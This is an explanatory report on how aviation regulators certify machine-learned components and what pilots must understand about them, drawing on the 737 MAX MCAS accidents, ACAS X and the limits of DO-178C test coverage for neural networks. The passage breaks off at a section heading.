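# Certifying autonomy and understanding it: how aerospace regulators treat machine-learned components

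## Certifying a system and understanding it: two different questions

Certification, in aviation, is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its stated use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this finding in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes it in the European Union. Both agencies developed their methods around equipment whose behaviour engineers write out in advance, first as requirements and then as code. Manufacturers now also seek approval for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These components raise two questions, whether somebody has shown them to be safe for their stated use and whether the operator (the pilot, air traffic controller or remote supervisor who uses them) knows when to rely on them.

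*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a simple example from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do the same job but needs heavy computation. Collins instead used a compact neural network, a mathematical function whose internal numbers, or weights, training adjusts until its outputs match a set of examples. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function gave pilots no new capability and that the company chose it to try out the route to certification.

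As evidence of safety, Collins described the network, its purpose, the conditions in which it should work, and its training data and procedure. It also supplied test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed, in a paper specific to the project, how evidence of this kind could satisfy its rules.

Suppose that, two hours into a flight, the network suggests an altitude well above the one the pilot would have picked. The pilot may have no idea whether the network allows for turbulence or only for fuel, whether today's take-off weight is within the range that the training data covered, or whether the suggestion is based on the current wind or on a forecast loaded before departure, even if a test report on the ground answers all of these questions.

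### What a regulator approves

"Certified" can refer to several kinds of approval, which do not all apply to the same thing. A type certificate approves the design of a whole product, such as an aircraft or an engine. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that an already approved aircraft must go through certification again if a learned component is added.

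The FAA publishes technical standard orders (TSOs), each a minimum standard for one kind of device, and authorises manufacturers to produce devices that meet them. Installing a device in a particular aircraft requires further approval. Some devices also have functions that no TSO covers, and a subcommittee on the subject recommended to the FAA that these go through special project approval, among other routes.

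Finally, an airline needs approval for its operation, which covers its procedures, maintenance, and crew training. Honeywell Aerospace's *Regulatory Readiness Level (RRL) Checklist*, written for builders of new kinds of aircraft such as air taxis, accordingly tracks type certification and the approval to fly paying passengers separately. This division affects the pilot with the puzzling altitude, because the people who examine a component's design and those who examine a crew's training work under different approvals, often years apart.

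*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* outlines how the regulator reaches its finding on a product. The authority, in consultation with the applicant, first establishes the certification basis, the applicable regulations plus any special conditions. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, an agreed way of showing that those rules have been met. The finding depends on the intended function, which is what the applicant declares the system is for. Failure is therefore defined broadly and includes loss of the function, its malfunction, and the appearance of a function nobody intended.

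Applicants can propose new ways to show that a system complies with a safety rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the main safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, describes "acceptable means, but not the only means", of showing compliance, and does not have the force of law. Collins could therefore offer the FAA evidence about training data without waiting for a change to the rule.

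### Severity, probability and rigour

Under the same circular, engineers list the failure conditions, which are the effects that failures could have on the aircraft and the people aboard, and put each into one of five classes of severity. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that Europe applies the same rule to large aeroplanes. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how strictly a company must develop the component.

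| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Corresponding DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; a little more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more crew workload; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
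| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too overloaded to perform its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probabilities are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type. Each is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a type flies 100 million hours before the last one retires, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives an expected 0.1 catastrophic events, and a rate of 10⁻⁷ gives ten hazardous ones. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions. For catastrophic ones it requires more than a calculation, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

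These figures and pairings apply to large aeroplanes. The FAA refers to a "safety continuum" in its roadmap and suggests that, for a small uncrewed aircraft, DAL D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

A component's DAL sets how rigorously its developers must work to find and remove mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. Regulators ask for more of these planned activities where the potential harm is greater. The DAL is not a failure rate, so the last two columns of the table do not mean that a DAL A component fails once in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate a failure probability for a valve or a relay because they can measure and combine the rates at which such parts break. A design error, however, is present in every copy from the first day and appears whenever its triggering conditions occur. As the software-testing company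 Rapita Systems observes, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors.

It follows that a DAL is also silent on how well a component performs. Suppose a company writes a requirement that a detector shall find nine obstacles in ten, and then develops the detector to the highest level. The result would be very strong grounds for believing that it finds nine in ten. (Whether a regulator would accept such a requirement for that function is a matter for the safety assessment.)

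Collins's cruise-level network has DAL D because it only makes recommendations to a pilot, who then decides. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System (2026)*, a research report for the FAA, concerns a function at DAL A, the most stringent level. The function probably has that level because bad guidance close to the ground leaves little time to recover. Both systems use machine learning, but their levels differ because the level depends on the harm a failure could do.

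### What an operator has to know

An operator understands a system well enough to rely on it when they know what function it performs, the limits within which it works, its current state, and how well it is likely to do the task at hand. For the cruise-level network, the function might be to save fuel, without regard to comfort. Its limits are the weights, temperatures and other conditions its designers meant it to handle. Its state is whether it is running normally and on current data. Its likely performance is how good its suggestion will be on this leg, in tonight's winds.

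Regulators have come close to stating this definition. The FAA holds that pilots need a solid understanding of the "modes, operation, and malfunction" of automation. EASA (2026), in a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, refers to the information people need about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Neither mentions likely performance on the task at hand, though EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists anticipating a system's behaviour among the operator's reasons for wanting explanations. Likely performance is also the hardest of the four to supply, because a manual can state a component's function and limits but not how it will perform in ten minutes' time.

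Trust is one of three ideas easily confused with understanding. It is a willingness to rely, and people can be willing to rely on something they know nothing about. EASA warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs, and those terms make sense only relative to how good the outputs are. EASA lists building trust among the purposes of explanation, while the FAA says its roadmap deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI because responsibility lies with the designer.

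Training can teach operators before the flight what the system does, what its limits are and what its alerts mean. During the flight, they have to learn its present state from a display, a sound or the behaviour of the aircraft. If the network loses its wind data and the instruments do not show this, even a well-trained pilot does not understand the system at that moment, and the remedy is a better instrument.

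Operators do not need to know the internal mechanism either. EASA notes that details of how a model works inside may help its developers but mean nothing to the person using it, so the agency separates explanations for engineers from explanations for operators. Ford told the panel covered by Evans that pilots do not care whether a neural network or conventional software does the job, only that it works and alerts them if it fails. This seems right about the mechanism, but it leaves out the case in which a component runs exactly as designed, without a fault or alert, and still makes a poor suggestion. An operator who knows only that the system is working has no defence against that case.

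People can also misunderstand a system by treating it as a person, and the FAA has a separate principle against this. A pilot who thinks of a learned component as a colleague will expect it to make human mistakes, but its malfunctions are notably different, and nobody can reason or negotiate with it.

### How the two judgements differ

Often a design is acceptable only because the crew will notice a failure and deal with it. The FAA then expects the applicant to verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make this judgement, using simulator or flight tests where the situation is complex. They do not quantify it, because the FAA regards calculating probabilities for crew error as not currently feasible. If the indication is recognisable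 and the workload tolerable, the applicant may assume in the analysis that the crew takes the required action.

A safety assessment can include probabilities as low as one in a billion while treating a human response as certain. This convention is defensible because nobody has a credible alternative figure. But it is a judgement about crews in general, made before the aircraft enters service, and it does not establish what a particular pilot will know on a particular flight.

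| | Certification | Operator understanding |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A design, for a stated function under stated conditions | One person's knowledge of the system at a given moment |
| Who judges | The regulator, on the applicant's evidence | The operator; instructors and examiners can check part of it beforehand |
| When | Before entry into service, and again after changes | Throughout use |
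| On what evidence | Analyses, tests, development records, service experience | Training, displays, alerts, past experience with the system |
| What happens when it fails | An unsafe design enters service, and the regulator may have to order changes to every aircraft | The operator follows a bad output or rejects a good one |

Certification and understanding can each exist without the other. A pilot who accepts every altitude the cruise-level network suggests is using an approved component without understanding it. The harm is slight, since a poor cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel. But the network's low grade depends on the pilot weighing each suggestion before acting. If pilots stop doing so, the basis for the grade is false, even though the certification file has not changed. EASA acknowledges the general point when it writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

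Much certified equipment works well even when its operators understand little about it. In normal flight, few airline pilots think about the yaw damper, which suppresses the side-to-side swing of the tail. It does one thing in nearly all conditions, and its absence is noticeable. Understanding starts to matter when a system's performance varies with conditions and the operator has a choice to make about it.

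The opposite case is most familiar from flight testing. A test pilot in an experimental aircraft may know exactly at which speeds the prototype's automatic control becomes unreliable, and may keep well clear of them. The FAA welcomes experimental flying as a way to gain experience with AI without the assurance it would demand for scheduled passenger service. The pilot's knowledge makes those flights safer, but it does not make the prototype fit to carry passengers, because the next pilot will not have that knowledge and because the test pilot may know that the prototype is not good enough.

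### Learned components and the authority they receive

Components trained on data make both questions harder to answer. In a conventional project, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the connection. The FAA writes that neural networks break these links, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to the requirement they serve.

If tests show that a component gives a good answer in 99 cases out of 100 across its intended conditions, a regulator can ask how much harm a bad answer could do and what else would catch it. The pilot, however, receives a single answer and wants to know whether it is a bad one. Weather radar and other imperfect instruments raise the same problem, but their weaknesses usually follow a rule that an instructor can state, such as that heavy rain nearby may hide a storm behind it. A trained network's errors may not follow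 any rule that a person could put into words.

A different worry, that the component may change in service, applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system comes out of training fixed. It does not alter in service, its developer can assure it before use, and if the developer retrains it on new data then the new version needs assurance of its own. A learning system goes on adapting in operation. Nobody can qualify each of its versions, since there is a new one all the time, and the assurance would have to cover the process of learning itself. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic, and thinks they may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. (Some specialists write "off-line" and "on-line" learning for the same distinction. The FAA avoids these terms because "on-line" suggests the Internet.)

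The cruise-level network is learned AI. Ford told the panel that Collins froze it after training and verifying it, and that the same input gives the same output every time. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification engineer who moderated the discussion, said that the challenge is proving predictability and that certification exists to do this. Repeatability is useful to an engineer, who can repeat an input on a test bench as often as needed, but it does little to help a pilot predict the next suggestion. A pilot almost never meets the same combination of weight, wind and temperature twice.

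What the operator needs to foresee depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA sorts AI applications into levels on this basis, and its 2024 concept paper gives the main definitions. At Level 1, assistance to a human, the operator makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A systems augment what a person perceives or takes in, and Level 1B systems help the person choose a decision or action. One of the use cases in EASA's paper, a system that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot, is Level 1. By the same definition, the cruise-level network belongs at 1B.

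At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the operator oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA divides the level into cooperation (2A), in which the system helps the operator achieve the operator's own goal, and collaboration (2B), in which the two work towards a shared goal. Automatic taxiing is an example. Evans reports that Joby Aviation, a developer of air taxis, has demonstrated an aircraft that stopped for an unexpected object on the taxiway without pilot action. Such a function would be Level 2 if a pilot were watching and able to take over. The 2024 paper's name for this level, "human-AI teaming", is hard to reconcile with the FAA's insistence that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot.

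Level 3 is advanced automation, where the system has full authority to make and implement decisions. A person safeguards it remotely at 3A, and nobody supervises it at 3B. A cargo drone that chooses and flies its own route, with someone on the ground who can step in, would be 3A. EASA's guidance reached Level 3 only recently, in a draft third issue of the concept paper released for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA's scale now also has a Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an operator or bearing on any decision.

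The levels classify systems by their authority, while the DAL sets the rigour of development according to the harm a failure could cause. The two vary independently, so a landing aid that only advises the pilot may need a far stricter DAL than a function that does something trivial entirely by itself. The level does affect what the operator must understand. At Level 1 the pilot judges one suggestion at a time and can ignore it. At Level 2 the system is already acting, and the pilot must notice an error soon enough to override it. At Level 3A the remote supervisor may be attending to something else when the call for help arrives, and must then work out both the situation and the system's condition from scratch. At Level 3B there is no operator during the flight, so whoever decides to launch the aircraft must judge its limits beforehand.

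## What existing rules require pilots to know, tested on the 737 MAX and ACAS X

Manufacturers of large aeroplanes have to consider what pilots know, under rules that predate any application to certify a learned component. Two are design rules, and the others concern the flight manual and the training pilots complete for each aircraft type.

The design rule closest to the subject is section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA adopted in May 2013. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes have a rule with the same number, next to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* says the American rule is meant to reduce crew errors that stem from design. The current text, in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the applicant to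 show that trained crews can safely carry out every task involved in the equipment's intended function, both with that equipment alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. Crews must get the information those tasks require, clearly and in time to use it. Behaviour that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage their own mistakes.

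The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) explains how to show compliance. An applicant may argue that a new design is similar to an approved one, describe and analyse it, have pilots evaluate it in a mock-up or simulator, or test it formally in flight. How much of this the FAA expects depends on how new and complicated the equipment is.

Section 25.1309, which links the severity of a failure to its permitted probability, also requires the aeroplane to alert the crew to unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act correctly. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last amended this section, a draft required the applicant to provide this information. Canada's regulator objected that a company might then think a document or a training course would be enough. The FAA rewrote the sentence to require the aeroplane and its systems to provide the information, so a manual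 cannot replace a missing alert.

The Airplane Flight Manual, which the FAA approves, must contain the information needed to fly the aircraft safely, including normal, non-normal and emergency procedures. Manufacturers also write a longer Flight Crew Operating Manual, which pilots study and use but the FAA does not approve. An FAA panel called the Flight Standardization Board decides what training pilots need for an aircraft type and what extra training they need to move from one version to another. In Europe, EASA approves a manufacturer's proposals for such training alongside the design.

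| Requirement | What the crew should get | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | Equipment they can use, with predictable behaviour | Analyses, simulator evaluations and tests with pilots |
| 25.1309(c) | Timely information from the aircraft about unsafe conditions | Safety assessment covering alerts and the crew's response |
| Flight manual | Limits and procedures | The text itself, with supporting analysis and tests |
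| Training boards | Knowledge and skills for the type | The manufacturer's list of differences; trial training and check flights |

Together, these rules cover a system's function, limits and current state. Apart from requiring predictable behaviour, they barely address how well a system will do the task at hand. The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a more basic weakness, because pilots did not even know that its MCAS flight-control function existed.

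### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they tend to push the nose up further. In a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall, the control column would have felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

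MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it operated. When the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. It moved the stabiliser back once the angle fell. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if they released the switches while the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

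The repetition mattered because each command started from the stabiliser's current position. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot takes back only 1.5. The aircraft is 1 degree out of trim after one cycle and 4 degrees out after four. The pilot has to pull on the column to make up the difference, and the stabiliser can eventually overpower the elevator, the smaller surface that the column moves. Two cutout switches between the pilots removed electrical power from the stabiliser's motor, after which the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

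### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" failure condition, two grades below catastrophic. The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement and could oppose it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the heavy control forces and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The rating and the assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

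An immediate response meant one that took about four seconds. The FAA had told test pilots to wait before correcting a simulated failure, typically one second to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that applicants seemed to treat this instruction as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. Over a full command of nine or ten seconds, it would move about two and a half degrees.

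The review team found no studies to support the four-second figure. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had measured substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. The three-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Unlike an airline pilot on a scheduled flight, a test pilot also knows which failure is coming and what to do about it.

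Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots dealt with the movement. But its engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, the fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the fault's other effects. In a real aircraft these include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots' responses.

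Applying Section 25.1302 might have revealed the problem. The rule requires equipment to work for the crew in combination with other equipment, so an evaluation would have had reason to include the other alerts. But Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply, and nobody assessed it against the rule. The MAX was a modification of an approved design, and the FAA's procedure for modifications concentrated on the changed parts and whatever they affected. MCAS also did not fit easily under a rule about equipment for the crew's use, since pilots never switched it on.

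### Why it was not in the manual

In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the operating manual, at about the time it extended the function from high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds. The review team found no formal process that required engineers, training specialists and certification staff to agree on the removal. The argument put to the FAA, in emails that later became public, was that MCAS was invisible to crews and operated only far outside normal flight. This was roughly true of the original function when it worked correctly, but with a false sensor reading, the later version could act minutes after an ordinary take-off.

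Boeing also reasoned that pilots would experience an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. It had a commercial motive too, which the US House transportation committee documented in 2020. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without costly simulator sessions, and having to explain a new function put that at risk.

The FAA had raised the concern that many small differences from the older 737 might together justify more training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to add the differences up, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. The training board then judged the training without full knowledge of MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training about how MCAS worked. The board's check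 flights would have been a weak safeguard even with full knowledge of MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they paired an experienced airline captain with an experienced test pilot and did not evaluate how crews performed.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker began as the aircraft left the runway, and his airspeed and altitude disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it up again. Later, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. All 189 people aboard died.

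Another crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After several cycles they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser trim. When he restored power the problem returned, so he cut it again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. These pilots had never heard of MCAS, but they recognised its effect and knew how to stop it. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. Indonesia's final accident report lists among the contributing factors that manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS, and that the log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them.

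On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name a few days later.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor gave a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain only partly reversed the first command. He fully reversed the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then evidently used them, as the directive prescribed. But with the power off and the nose still trimmed down, they had to keep pulling on the column, and the manual wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases. About half a minute before impact,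 the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which implies that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

Missing knowledge alone explains the second crash less well than the first. By then pilots had been told what the failure would look like and what to do about it, but they had not practised doing it at speed, with the stick shaker going and the aircraft already badly out of trim. The training syllabus included a runaway stabiliser in the simulator but did not specifically teach how wheel forces grow with airspeed.

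### What has changed since 2019

Most of the changes to the aircraft, listed in the FAA's summary of its review (FAA, 2020), reduced what the pilots have to do. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and a limit on how far it can move the stabiliser leaves the pilots enough control to fly with the column alone. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure.

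Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and the training board added MCAS to its requirements. Airline pilots of varied experience took part in the simulator evaluations. This time the FAA included compliance with 25.1302.

The wider reforms have gone more slowly. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, developing proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and requiring systems that help crews work out which problem to deal with first. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, acts on safety-critical controls without a pilot's command. Section 115 calls for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times,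 and section 116 for alerting systems that help crews set priorities. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX versions from section 116, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

The FAA amended section 25.1309, effective 26 September 2024, and the phrase "in a timely manner" now applies to the crew's corrective action. The agency counts *System Design and Analysis*, the circular it revised at the same time, as part of its continuing work on section 115. But none of the NTSB recommendations that the rule lists as addressed are from 2019.

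As of August 2026, Section 25.1302 had not changed, and its only listed source was still the 2013 rule. The FAA lists the accompanying guidance, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), as active. The review team had recommended revising this guidance to clarify how the rule applies to a modified aircraft and to bring in specialists in airline operations.

### ACAS X: advice that no pilot could derive

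A collision avoidance system is the last protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible within seconds, issues a resolution advisory, which is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or level off, for example. Airliners have carried TCAS II for decades, and its logic consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X is the FAA's intended successor. Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, has had an industry standard since 2018.

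Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos described the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Engineers represent an encounter by a few quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two could meet, and the advisory already in force. A model gives the probability of each next state for every possible advisory. Engineers then assign costs, with a very large one for a near collision and small ones for disturbing the crew or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected total cost of every advisory in every state:

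Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the expected total cost of giving advisory *a* in state *s*, C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that state *s′* comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum assumes that the system gives the best advisory from then on. The results go into tables, which are fixed before the equipment enters service.

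In flight, the system's sensors cannot determine the exact state, so it assigns weights to several possible states, looks up the costs for each and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted average cost. For example, with invented numbers, if it gives 80% weight to state A, where climbing costs 0.02 and descending 0.05, and 20% to state B, where climbing costs 0.30 and descending 0.04, climbing averages 0.076 and descending 0.048. The system advises the pilot to descend, although climbing is better in the more likely state, and a pilot who knew only that state would think the advisory wrong.

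The ACAS X tables come from optimising over a model rather than from training on examples, so they are not strictly a learned component. But they share the feature that troubles people about learned components, which is that no engineer chose the individual decisions and no pilot could recite them. Researchers have also approximated the tables of ACAS Xu, a version for drones, with neural networks.

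International procedures nevertheless require pilots to follow an advisory at once, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller instructs otherwise. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. The two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who acts on their own judgement instead can cause a collision. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew descended as TCAS II advised and the other, advised to climb, followed a controller's instruction to descend. The collision killed 71 people.

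Several things make this acceptable despite the opaque tables. The system gives only a few instructions, and pilots are trained to respond to each in one way, with a modest change of vertical speed that rarely creates a new danger. Developers can test the fixed logic in millions of simulated encounters before anyone depends on it. The instructions and displays are essentially those of TCAS II, so pilots do not need to learn a new behaviour. An explanation would also be of no use to them a few seconds before a possible collision.

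Training does not guarantee compliance, however. Kuchar and Drumm, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), examined radar recordings of pilots responding to TCAS II advisories to climb. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the wrong way. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft and relied on their own judgement, although the procedures forbid manoeuvring against an advisory. There is no reason to think that better tables alone would change these habits. The researchers behind ACAS X did, however, include the delays in their model. In published versions the pilot's reaction time is random, so the optimisation favours advice that still works if the response comes late, whereas Boeing's assessment of MCAS had assumed a fixed reaction time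 of four seconds.

### What a crew needs to know

The comparison suggests that a simple mechanism is not necessarily safer for its users than an obscure one, and that pilots do not need to know how a system computes its output. ACAS X uses tables that nobody can read, but pilots can work with it because they know that the function exists, what it will do and how to respond. MCAS's logic can be described in a paragraph, but pilots did not know that the function existed or what it would do, and the response they had been taught depended on recognising a failure that nobody had described to them.

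The best objection to requiring pilots to know only what a system does, and not how it works, draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review. It found that information about MCAS was critical to pilots' understanding of how it interacted with the trim system and the angle-of-attack inputs, which sounds like knowledge of the mechanism. A pilot who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have connected a stick shaker on one side, disagreeing instruments and a moving trim wheel, and seen a single fault where the Lion Air crew faced several. If so, the two kinds of knowledge are not separate, and a rule that requires only the first makes it easy for manufacturers to leave out whatever they prefer to call the second, as Boeing did when it removed MCAS from the manual.

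The objection is right that 737 MAX pilots should have been told the function's inputs, the conditions that trigger it, its effect on the aircraft, and the signs that it has gone wrong. But they did not need to know its computation, such as the formula that set the length of a nose-down command. A workable test is whether a fact about the inside of a system would change what a pilot expects or does. The function's reliance on one sensor passes that test. By the same test, ACAS X training should include facts such as the system's inability to give advice about an aircraft without a working transponder, but not the cost tables.

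Manufacturers can apply the test when they can say in advance what makes a system go wrong, as Boeing could have done for a false sensor reading. If developers cannot describe the circumstances in which a trained network gives poor answers, the manufacturer cannot list them in the manual, and the existing rules on crew information provide no alternative.

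## Why ordinary software checks fail on learned components

Conventional software can also go wrong in circumstances that nobody has described. To find those circumstances before the equipment flies, manufacturers follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. The FAA and EASA accept it as a means of compliance. It lets companies choose how to program but lists objectives they must meet, with more at higher DALs. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 objectives for verification alone.

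### What DO-178C requires

Developers write requirements at three levels of detail. System requirements state the overall purpose, high-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that this layering lets developers deal with different concerns at each stage. Developers also maintain traceability, which means they record links from every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and from every piece of code back to a requirement.

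Testers derive tests from the requirements and include both ordinary and abnormal inputs. A tool records structural coverage, meaning which parts of the program the tests exercise. At DAL C the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B they must also produce both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

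An invented example shows how the checks work together. An airliner's best cruising level starts at 30,000 feet and rises by 1,000 feet for every tonne of fuel burned, up to eight tonnes. After x tonnes, the level in thousands of feet is 30 + x. Suppose a programmer mistakenly adds a line that applies 20 + 3x whenever x is more than 5. A reviewer who traces the line backwards finds no requirement for it. A tester who tries x = 2 gets the right answer, 32, but the coverage tool reports that the extra line never ran.

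### The same mistake in a neural network

The following network has the same fault. Its numbers are invented, but training could produce something like it. It has one input, x, and two neurons, a and b. Each neuron computes a small sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative.

a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, 5 − x)

y = 3a + 2b + 17

The output y is the recommended level in thousands of feet. At x = 2 both neurons equal 3, so y is 9 + 6 + 17 = 32, which is correct. At x = 8, a is 9, b is 0 and y is 44, but the right answer is 38. Most airliners may not fly as high as 44,000 feet. Up to five tonnes the network computes exactly 30 + x, and beyond that it computes 20 + 3x, like the faulty program.

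The test at x = 2 executes all three lines and activates both neurons. The program has no decisions to cover, because processors can take the larger of two numbers in a single instruction. This one test, which the program passes, therefore satisfies the coverage criteria of every DAL, including A, without revealing the fault. The same is true of networks of practical size. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input covered all of the code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this happens because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

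A stricter rule might apply to neurons instead of lines, and require each neuron to be positive in some tests and zero in others. That would probably catch the fault here, because b is zero only from five tonnes upwards and a tester would have to include a case in that range. But a network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together. The 300-neuron networks researchers have built for ACAS Xu have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10⁹⁰. Not all of them can occur, but a set of tests can put every neuron in both states and still miss nearly all of those that do. According to Luettig and colleagues, studies have found that covering neurons does not cover a network's behaviour the way covering lines does for ordinary code.

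### Weights, requirements and data

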